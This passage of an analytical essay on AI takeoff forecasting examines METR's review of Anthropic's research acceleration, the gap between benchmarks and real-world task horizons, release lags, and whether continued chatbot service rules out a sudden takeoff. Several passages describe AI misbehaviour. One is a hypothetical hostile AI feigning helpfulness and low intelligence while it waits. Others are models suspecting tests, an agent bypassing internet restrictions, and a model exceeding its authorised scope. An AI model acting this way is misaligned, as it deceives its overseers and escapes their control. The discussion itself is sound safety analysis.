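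McCandlish's argument is a good reason to withhold a training recipe, but a weaker one to withhold a growth rate or a measure of how much work AI does. Competitors could learn from those figures that something is working, but not how to copy it. Anthropic could also let outside auditors or a government agency see the most sensitive measurements and publish the rest.

In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate for the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close that estimate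 was to 2.

Readers therefore have to rely largely on trust in METR. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is somewhat reassuring because it means they weren't confirming what they already believed.

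### Sixteen minutes of real work

Naam questions the value of the benchmarks. In September he had only OpenAI's records of how often its models completed real research tasks. By November, Google had published a similar chart, and OpenAI had extended its own using a revised method. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts AI's 80% time horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for impossible or ambiguous requests and faults in the tools the AI used.

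Forecasters had expected much more. Among the models METR tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points on the ECI. By extending that relationship, Naam gets predictions of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the actual figures. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

Some of that gap was predictable. METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the project might need only a tenth of the time. Dividing the predictions by ten still leaves them three to four times too long. The rest could come from the messiness of real work, such as unclear instructions and results that no program can grade.

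A fixed gap wouldn't matter much to a forecast of rapid takeoff. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 20 months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. A few months is a short period, and employees may have given better models harder tasks of the same length. But if the pattern continues, benchmark trends will greatly overstate how soon AI can do research by itself.

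Short tasks can still add up to a lot of help. A researcher might give an AI 40 tasks a day, each of which would take a person 12 minutes. If the AI succeeds at 80% of them, it does 6.4 hours of human work. If handing over and checking each task takes three minutes, the researcher spends two hours on this. An AI that can't be trusted with an afternoon's work could therefore more than double what some researchers produce, if they can split their work into small enough pieces.

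Anthropic's staff described roughly this kind of help to METR, so a horizon of 16 minutes doesn't refute an acceleration by a factor of about 2. Naam measured how much work AI can do unaided at two companies, while METR measured how quickly models are improving at a third. Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company has published too little, and he calls its redactions irresponsible. His evidence does weaken the argument's next step, from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them.

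### How forecasters reacted

Several forecasters, including Eli Lifland, shortened their timelines in November. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

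Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly, because he had already expected something similar. He says a naive extrapolation would put fully autonomous self-improvement less than a year away. He was surprised that so many others were surprised. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

How much someone like Greenblatt should change their view depends on the true figure in METR's range. If it is 2, the speed-up would be several times what he expected. If it is 1.3 and AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up, AI would have made progress about 23% faster, which is what he predicted.

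Naam thinks forecasters should move in the other direction. He praises METR and the AI Futures Project for doing their best without data from real work, but says that now such data exist, they should use them instead of benchmark trends. Todd's extrapolation is open to a similar objection because it assumes AI will keep taking over research at its recent pace. AI may already be doing the easiest work, and what remains could include the long, poorly defined tasks at which OpenAI's and Google's models still usually fail.

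## What does it show if an AI system keeps answering people?

Anyone can check whether an AI company's chatbot still answers, but few people can see how much research the company's models do. Chatbots have kept answering while capability scores climbed. This shows very little about whether the climb is gradual, because a company could go through a very fast takeoff without interrupting its service.

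### The argument from continued service

No standard written version of the argument seems to exist, so one has to assemble it from the premises it needs. In its strongest form, it treats continued service as evidence, not proof:

1. A sudden jump would probably end ordinary service. The company would move its computing power to research, or withdraw the system to keep the advantage for itself, or the system would stop needing people and ignore them.
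2. Service has continued while capabilities have risen.
3. So a sudden jump probably isn't happening, and the rise is gradual.

The argument has some appeal, because it is hard to imagine a company selling help with spreadsheets while a superintelligence develops nearby. But its only evidence is that the system replies, whereas Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff rests on how useful AI has become and how much people pay for it.

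"Keeps answering" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. Anyone can confirm that a public service answers by typing a question. A company's newest system may not be public, in which case only people with access to the company can confirm that it answers. To find out whether a system accepts correction, its developers have to try to retrain it, restrict it or turn it off. A system could summarize contracts flawlessly for every customer who asks and still resist retraining. A reply from a chatbot is therefore no evidence that people control the most advanced AI.

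### Serving one model while training the next

A language model is a very large file of numbers. Training changes the numbers until the model performs well. The company then stops changing them and loads identical copies onto many chips, where each copy turns users' text into replies. Conversations normally don't change the numbers. If a chatbot seems to remember an earlier conversation, the company's software has usually added stored notes from that conversation to the new message.

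Meanwhile, the company uses other chips to run experiments and train a successor, which is a separate file. When the successor is ready, the company can direct users to it, and often keeps the old model running for those who still want it.

Suppose a company releases a model in March, and its successor becomes superhuman on the night of 10 September. A user who asks the March model for a recipe on 11 September gets the same sort of recipe as the day before. The user can infer from the reply what the company could build by March and that some of its chips are still running, but nothing about the successor.

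The argument would be stronger if the system serving customers were also the one improving itself, because users would then be in contact with the system whose abilities were rising. Today's services mostly run on fixed copies, although companies do change a public model's instructions, tools and filters, and may one day sell models that learn continuously.

Training can also slow down while service continues. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while it was racing to meet growing demand for Claude. Customers couldn't have detected that delay, or a sudden acceleration, from the fact that Claude still answered.

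### Would a jump need the customers' chips?

The same chips can be used to serve customers, make models more capable or make them safer, as Gan points out. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so it could presumably move much of that power to research quickly. The gain would depend on how much of it users take up.

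| Company and period | Serving users | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% | About 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 34% | At least 66% |

The OpenAI estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also reports that research took a larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, the table shows shares of computing spending. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The 2026 row comes from Tom's Hardware's analysis of the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Of $8.95 billion in computing spending, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion to serving free users.

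If Anthropic had cut off every user in the first half of 2026, it would have had about 50% more computing power for research. OpenAI would have doubled its computing power for research by doing the same in 2025. But OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so it could have got the same increase by waiting about six months.

Research might speed up by less than its computing power grows. In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a relationship Gan chose for illustration. Under that assumption, 50% more computing power makes research about 22% faster, and doubling it makes research about 41% faster. Even if research speed rose in proportion to computing power, cutting off users would at most double research speed at either company.

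In the last weeks of a race, a company might want to move chips from answering users to research, even for a small gain, but it probably couldn't move all of them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run copies of these models for their own cloud customers, and a developer may not have enough control over those chips to reassign them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). These services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025, and they could keep answering people even if the developer moved its other chips to research.

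A company can also ration access instead of cutting users off. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic capped usage during peak hours and, according to one source, scheduled training around those hours to reduce costs. Another option is to rent more chips. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts.

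Rationing access wouldn't be a reliable sign of a takeoff, since Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its supply of computing power. When Anthropic capped usage, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Either a takeoff at Anthropic or a popular new feature could lead the company to tell customers to come back later.

Greater efficiency lets a laboratory move chips to research without reducing service. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A laboratory that used half its chips for customers and grew at those rates could provide the same amount of service a year later with about 11% of its chips, leaving 89% for research. Demand usually grows too, so a real company would have fewer chips to spare. But Anthropic still reduced the share it spent on paying customers, from at most 44% in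 the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later, while its revenue rose 14-fold.

In Gan's 18-month takeoff scenario, customers never lose service. They get 45% of the computing power throughout, and their supply grows eightfold because the total does. The AI makes half of its progress from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI in the last three months. The scenario shows that better service and a rapid takeoff are compatible, but it isn't evidence that companies would keep giving customers 45%, because Gan assumed that share.

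When Gan does cut customers off, takeoff is slower. Under one policy, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then resumes development and gives safety research whatever development doesn't need. Customers get nothing for 30 months, and takeoff ends a year later than it would have at full speed. The AI Futures Project also lists the option of a pause in which all computing power goes to customers. They would then have the most computing power while nobody was making AI more capable. So a laboratory that obviously moved chips away from its customers wouldn't necessarily be having a sudden takeoff.

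### Would the owner withdraw the system?

A company with a superhuman AI might want to keep it to itself, as Yudkowsky and others have feared. It could do so and still sell its older model, which would bring in money without giving away the advantage.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. By the autumn it had signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. If takeoff lasted a year or more, a company in that position would badly want its customers' payments. But Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could easily manage without revenue during a takeoff of a few weeks.

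Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic is also selling Claude to as many businesses as it can supply. At least one leading laboratory therefore sees no need to choose between serving customers and pursuing a takeoff, although this could change if it built a system it considered too valuable or too dangerous to share.

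A company that wanted to hide a breakthrough would also have a reason to keep its old model running. If a popular chatbot disappeared, customers would notice within minutes, and rivals and governments would notice soon afterwards. Fear might be a more plausible reason to withdraw the service. If staff found that a new system had been deceiving them, they might shut everything down until they knew which other models were affected.

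### Would the system stop needing people?

Even if a superintelligence had no use for the people who built it, it could safely ignore them only once it could protect its chips, keep the power on and replace broken parts without human help. Until then, people would probably switch it off if it refused to answer.

A capable system with aims of its own would have a strong reason to keep answering normally. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical hostile AI that waits a year until it can build a superweapon. It could spend that year being helpful and pretending to be less intelligent than it is. We would expect polite, competent answers from both an obedient system and a hostile one waiting for its chance.

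Keeping up such a pretence might be difficult, because the system would have to behave consistently in every test, including tests it didn't recognise as tests. Developers therefore have reason to look hard for deception, for example by comparing how a system behaves when it seems to believe it is being watched with how it behaves when it seems to believe it isn't. A customer who gets a good answer hasn't tested for deception in this way.

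The hostile system might also be separate from the public service. If it were an internal model, unchanged copies of its predecessor would keep replying to customers until someone, or the new system itself, turned them off.

### How much should an answer change someone's mind?

Whether a jump is happening now is a different question from whether one will ever happen. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a sudden jump in the next ten years, equally likely in any of them, and a 50% chance to no jump. Suppose also that a jump would certainly stop the service. A year then passes without an interruption. If a jump was coming, there was a 90% chance that it would come later than this year, so the new probability is:

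(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = about 47%

Even with the argument's main premise fully granted, a year of continuous service lowers the probability in this example by only about three percentage points. After five such years, the probability would be 33%.

Now suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a sudden takeoff is already under way. If it isn't, the service has a 99% chance of continuing over the next few weeks. Let q be the chance that it continues if a takeoff is under way. The service does continue, and the new probability is:

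0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8 × 0.99)

| Chance that service continues during a sudden takeoff (q) | Probability of a takeoff, after seeing service continue |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 11.2% |
| 90% | 18.5% |
| 99% | 20% |

The strength of this evidence depends on q, the probability that a system would keep answering people during a takeoff. If q is 10%, continued service is strong evidence against a takeoff, but if q is 99%, it is almost no evidence. Nobody can measure q because no takeoff has happened yet. But chips, money, secrecy and deception all give reasons to expect service to continue, at least at first, so 90% is a much more reasonable guess than 10%.

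The number of companies also raises q. Epoch AI tracks five leading developers. Suppose a takeoff is equally likely at each of them, and the company where it happens always cuts off its own users at once. A customer who uses only one company's chatbot would have an 80% chance of continued service during a takeoff, until its effects spread. Seeing the service continue would lower the 20% probability of a takeoff only to about 17%. Watching all five companies would solve that problem, but not if the takeoff happened in a small laboratory with no customers, as Steven Byrnes expects.

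An interruption would be much more informative than an answer. With a q of 90%, a stoppage would raise the observer's estimate from 20% to 71%, because the example allows only a 1% chance of a stoppage for ordinary reasons. If technical failures, lawsuits and security scares made that chance 5%, the estimate would rise only to 33%. So someone could reasonably worry when a service stops answering without being much reassured by its usual replies.

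### Can many answers add up?

Getting an answer from a chatbot every day for a month provides little more evidence than getting one answer, because the 30 answers aren't independent. If the service survives the first day of a takeoff because the company runs it on separate chips and wants the revenue, it will probably survive the second day for the same reasons. If the answers were independent, with a q of 90% each time, they would lower the 20% to about 1.4%.

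A record of several years has the same problem. If a jump would end the service, everyone who gets an answer is asking before the jump is complete. People could therefore truthfully say, right up to the last day, that the service had always answered. Their record would be good evidence about the 99% figure, the reliability of the service in ordinary times, but not about q. Similarly, four years of driving without a crash don't show whether the car's airbag works.

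The shorter the jump, the fewer days there are to observe it. Suppose a two-week jump is certain to happen at some point in the next ten years. The chance that it is under way on a randomly chosen day in that period is only about 0.4%, so even a perfect test for a jump in progress would nearly always come back negative. For an 18-month takeoff, the chance would be 15%. Checking whether a system still answers people is therefore more likely to catch a long takeoff than the sudden one it is supposed to rule out.

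### What can people learn from contact with AI?

The content of a system's answers can be much more useful evidence than the fact that it keeps answering. Every public model shows that a company could build something at least that good by its release date. Suppose a teacher keeps a private set of 100 hard problems and tries them on each new model. Scores of 40, 46 and 52 would suggest steady progress, while scores of 40, 46 and 85 would suggest a jump. The service might run without a break in both cases, so only the scores would show the difference. A model could spoil the test by deliberately doing badly, but the teacher would still know it could do at least as well as it scored.

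Using AI also gives people a chance to find faults while the consequences are still small. Millions of users try things that a company's testers never thought of. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, without fully endorsing it. It argues that releasing models can reveal whether they behave as intended and give regulators and the public time to adapt. The post quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who thinks a slower takeoff would allow "more time to figure out empirically how to solve the safety problem".

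The same post suggests that each generation of AI could help researchers make the next one safe. That works best if the next model isn't too different from the last. A new model may not have the faults that users found in the old one, but it could have worse ones. A commenter under the post doubts that people could judge the true abilities of an AI more intelligent than themselves, because they would have to ask it questions they didn't know the answers to.

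Another commenter guessed that time during a takeoff is ten times as valuable for safety research as time before it, because some of the field's early assumptions had turned out to be wrong. If that is roughly right, contact with capable models is very valuable. But someone else replied that a company can't simply choose a slow takeoff, since the speed depends mostly on the technology. Contact with AI is most useful if takeoff is gradual, but it isn't evidence that takeoff will be gradual.

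Companies have some control over how gradual progress looks to the public. If a laboratory holds back a year of small improvements and then releases them together, smooth progress looks like a jump. During that year, the old model would keep answering questions as well as before.

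## How far do public systems trail the ones inside the laboratories?

The release lag is the time between when a company has a model ready internally and when the public can use one of equal ability. A laboratory could hold back a year of improvements, but the lags that outsiders can date in 2026 seem to have lasted between one and about four months. Testing a company's best public chatbot therefore shows what the company could do at least one lag ago.

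The definition compares abilities because a company may never release a particular model. The Indian Express reports that METR's review of Anthropic included a 2022 model that METR calls "Unreleased 2022". Anthropic has kept it private for four years, but public models must have overtaken it long ago, so keeping it private no longer hides any abilities from the public.

### Recent cases

Anthropic now releases its strongest models in pairs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos.

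When news of Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, Anthropic said it didn't plan to release the model publicly, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 recalls in *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026). Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, which Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* describes as the company's first publicly available Mythos-class model.

Models 2, 3 and 4 are code names for more recent Anthropic models that METR studied before their release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. Model 4 appears in the same release's safety documentation only as an "internal model".

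OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra existed by 7 August, when the company discussed its possible cybersecurity risks. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced access for a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "over the coming days". A different, unreleased OpenAI model wrote the 722 mathematics manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also used that model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

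| Model | Ready or in use inside | Restricted release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | By March 2026, when METR tested it | April 2026 | As Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training finished in July 2026 | No plan in August | No plan in August |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training finished in August–September 2026 | As Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | As Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 |
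| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training finished in September–October 2026 | None reported | Not released by 18 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Due within days of 3 September |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | None reported | Not released by 6 October 2026 |

Several of these dates specify only the month, so the lags are ranges. Mythos Preview took at least 10 weeks to reach the public as Fable 5. Model 3 took between 6 and 14 weeks, and GPT-6 Astra took at least 27 days to reach even its first outside users.

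The lag for Model 2 ended when a public model matched it. In August, Anthropic gave Model 2 an AECI score of 162.79, only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, so Fable 5.1 may have matched Model 2 on 1 September. Fable 5.2 presumably did by 9 November. The lag was probably between one month and a little over four months.

The other two lags may not have ended. By 18 November, Model 4 had been finished for between 3 and 11 weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but it is unclear whether that model is as good at mathematics as the one that wrote the manuscripts.

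The public can use models from several companies, which shortens its lag behind the laboratories. Between 1 September and 17 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If one company delays a model, users may get something similar from another. But having other companies to turn to doesn't shorten the lag if the company that delays is far ahead of all its rivals, which is what people worried about a sudden takeoff expect.

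### Who counts as the public?

The lag also depends on what someone wants the model to do. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Data Science Dojo reports that Fable 5 could find software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. For writing attacks of that kind, ordinary users of Anthropic's models still don't have the capability the company had in June.

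That restriction is sensible, but it prevents members of the public from testing how well the newest model does some of the most dangerous tasks. They have to rely on the company's published scores or an outside evaluator.

Some outsiders, however, get access to new models before the official release date. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that selected partners had already been using Fable 5.2 in preview for some time. On the day Fable 5.2 was released, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The start-up had used a non-public Anthropic model, which Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny was Fable 5.2. The restricted releases in the table may therefore have begun before their official dates.

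Even with an identical model, a laboratory can do more than its customers. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that companies use "like 10,000x" as much computing power with their own AIs as the public does. That is a loose guess, but a company that runs thousands of copies on one research problem will learn things about its model that a person with a monthly subscription can't.

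### How much progress a lag hides

The amount of hidden progress depends on how fast the company is moving:

hidden progress, in months at the old rate = lag in months × current pace ÷ old pace

If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimates, a four-month lag hides eight months of progress at the old rate. The same lag hides about five months with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and a year with its upper figure of 3. Model 3's lag of 6 to 14 weeks would have hidden about two and a half to six and a half months.

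Benchmark scores provide a rough check. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) relays figures from METR's appendix showing that Anthropic's AECI scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. Model 4 scored 178.6, and Opus 5.5, the higher-scoring of the two public models listed, scored 174.5. That 4.1-point lead equals a little over three months of progress at the old rate, or less than two at the new one. In October, then, Anthropic's public models trailed its internal ones by a modest amount.

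The gap may have been somewhat larger than the scores suggest, because the tests are becoming too easy. Model 4 got more than half the answers right on each of the 15 benchmarks it took. When METR left out three benchmarks with faulty or extremely hard questions, Model 4's score rose by another 1.1 points.

(These scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's August figures. If they were, Mythos 5.1 would have been 11 points better than Mythos 5 after only 12 weeks, so the scale has probably changed.)

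A lag of a few months would matter much more during a rapid takeoff. In the forecast by Chan and colleagues, progress reaches ten times its starting speed after about 17 months. A three-month lag would then hide as much progress as two and a half years at the starting speed. To keep that gap from growing, companies would have to test and release models ten times as quickly, at the time when careful testing mattered most.

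The lag also delays the evidence that would settle arguments about takeoff. In August, Anthropic had suggested that its recent gains might be a one-time step. According to 新智元, METR tested this by using Mythos 5 and earlier models to draw two lines, one for a single step and one for a lasting acceleration, and comparing them with the scores of Model 2, Model 3, Opus 5.5 and Model 4. The acceleration line was off by 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for the step line, and did better in 81% of METR's statistical resamples. Only Opus 5.5 of those four models was public in October, so an outsider would have had just one new score, too few for a useful version of the test.

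### The largest step in public

Epoch AI lists the models that have set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The largest step from one public record-holder to the next is about 6 points. At a rate of 15 points a year, that is about five months of progress.

Epoch's list is good evidence that the public hasn't yet seen a discontinuity in overall capability. A jump worth two years of progress, the size Steven Byrnes's critic had in mind, would be about 30 points, and nothing on the list comes close. The list is much better evidence than the fact that chatbots kept answering during the same years, because a jump that large in a released model would have shown up in it.

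A score averaged over many subjects does not cover models that nobody outside the laboratories has tested, and it could miss a sudden improvement in one skill. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 differed by a factor of ten in how often they produced working attacks, and an averaged score would show only a small part of that difference.

A company could even make a sudden internal jump look gradual to the public. Suppose its newest model scores 30 points higher than anything on sale. The company first releases a weakened version that scores 6 points above the current record, then a less weakened one every three months. The public sees five ordinary steps over a year, at a rate of 24 points a year, and might reasonably describe this as a gradual acceleration, even though the company had the strongest model from the start.

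There is no sign that Anthropic has a large hidden lead. METR saw its unreleased scores up to October, and the newest model was about 4 points ahead of the public ones. The published evidence on the other large companies is older. METR tested internal models at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. Anyone confident that no other laboratory has a large hidden lead must be relying on the companies' commercial incentives or their own statements.

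### Stoppages without a jump

Continued service can't show that there has been no jump in capabilities, but an interruption is sometimes more informative. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it withheld the model from general release in April 2026 because of the large increase in its capabilities. But the stated reasons were different in three later cases.

- **Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.** Access stopped on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it was working to restore access. By 1 September it had a successor, Fable 5.1, on general release.
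- **OpenAI's September pause.** By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces this to an incident on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.
- **GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI shelved the public release it had planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which appeared on 28 September.

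Only the first of these took a public model away from its users. Someone who treated the disappearance of a leading chatbot as a sign of takeoff would have raised a false alarm in June, when the cause was trade law. This is a reason to assume that ordinary stoppages are fairly common when judging what an interruption means.

As the two OpenAI cases show, a company with no new model to sell looks the same from outside as one with a new model it doesn't trust. OpenAI had a finished or nearly finished GPT-6.1 Astra, while the public had only GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision to shelve the earlier version added about two and a half to seven weeks to the release lag. Caution about safety therefore tends to make public systems a worse guide to the frontier, though the delay may be worth it.

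A company's statement that it has no plans to release a model isn't much better as a guide. Anthropic said this about Mythos Preview in April and released a model of the same class in June. It said the same about Model 2 in August, while its staff were using the model heavily for coding, running agents and generating data.

### What would narrow the gap

The public could learn about internal models without being able to use them. In the clearest example so far, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that Model 2 existed, what the company used it for and some of its results. Such results are far more informative about takeoff than a month of conversations with a chatbot. According to 新智元, Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time on tasks from Anthropic's own research, compared with 85% for the company's human researchers.

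Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the disclosure was easy to overlook because it came in a routine safety document. The information was also about a month old when it was published, since the report covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic's previous report was more out of date. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that report made claims only about Opus 4.6 and weaker models. When METR published its review on 8 May, Mythos Preview had been publicly known for about a month, but neither the report nor the review covered it.

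How far the public trails therefore depends heavily on how often companies report. If scores rise by 29 points a year, a company that reports every three months can leave the public about 7 points behind just before each report. Monthly reports would cut that to between 2 and 3 points.

Outside evaluators can check what companies disclose. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. Such tests usually come near the end of the lag, when a company has decided to sell the model, so they don't cover models it keeps for itself. They are also getting harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion about being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

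METR's eleven-week review went further because it covered models with no release date. But The Indian Express quotes METR as saying its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic refused a small number of its requests. The public version also leaves out a table that forecast the scores of Anthropic's next models. That table would have helped outsiders judge how large the gap was about to become. For the earlier Frontier Risk Report, all four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

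So far, this access has depended on the companies' consent. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says METR's review was separate from that commitment. The review shows such access is possible, but it doesn't fulfil the promise. The company analysis that McCandlish promised is due to cover how well Anthropic complies with its own safety policy.

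Few binding rules apply to models that companies use only internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries go to officials, so they don't help the public directly. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September calls for internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

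For now, the public may learn more through ordinary financial law. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the material risks to its business. 新智元 reports that before its stock-market listing, Anthropic added a warning to its filing that future models might soon cross its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Congress could also use its existing powers to demand documents. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read METR's full report of about 100 pages.

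A narrower rule could require companies to publish the date staff began using each new model heavily, along with its scores on a few standard tests. The public would no longer have to wait for a release to learn that the most advanced models had improved. This rule would probably meet less resistance, because it wouldn't reveal how a model was built.

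## Must AI change the economy before it takes off?

It would be convenient if a takeoff had to show up first in output statistics and company accounts, because these are open to everyone, unlike a laboratory's internal models. That would require AI to come into wide economic use before its abilities took off, and that use to raise measured output early enough to serve as a warning. AI could be widely used without raising measured output in time.

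The definition of takeoff doesn't guarantee either condition. A laboratory could in principle have a capability takeoff without selling anything. The main reason to expect the economy to change first is Christiano's argument that people will build and pay for the weaker systems that come earlier.

### Tens of trillions of dollars

Christiano later restated his view in terms of revenue. In his slow takeoff, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so when AI automates the whole economy, that looks like an existing trend continuing. In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he said the biggest question was probably how large this revenue would get. If it reaches tens of trillions, he thinks takeoff will very likely be slow by his output-doubling test. If it only reaches tens or hundreds of billions, the speed of takeoff will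 depend heavily on how people value speculative investments in AI.

This version is easier to check early, because AI revenue can grow a thousandfold before world output changes noticeably. Christiano suggested a rough way to update on that revenue. Suppose that if takeoff is fast, annual AI revenue beforehand is equally likely to peak in any of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million and $10 trillion. Only two of those ranges are above $100 billion, so revenue has a one-in-three chance of passing that level before a fast takeoff, while it is nearly certain to pass it before a slow one. Seeing it happen therefore favours slow takeoff by three to one, and someone who started at 50% for a fast takeoff should drop to 25%.

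Steven Byrnes objected that Christiano had attributed to him a prediction he never made. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, which implies nothing about how much money language models will make. He also thought the early steps were too easy. Translation alone is an industry of about $60 billion a year, so ordinary AI was never likely to stop at $1 billion.

Christiano answered that if ordinary AI transforms the economy first, Byrnes's new kind of AI will arrive too late to make takeoff fast. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect some ceiling on AI revenue, even if they don't name one. That seems right, but the three-to-one figure depends on spreading probability evenly across the possible ceilings. Revenue passing $100 billion is no evidence to someone who always expected a ceiling between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

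### How a smooth rise can fail the test

A perfectly smooth rise can fail Christiano's test, which requires a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and never any more, and AI does the same kinds of work, so total output is simply the two added together. AI's output triples every year:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
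|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

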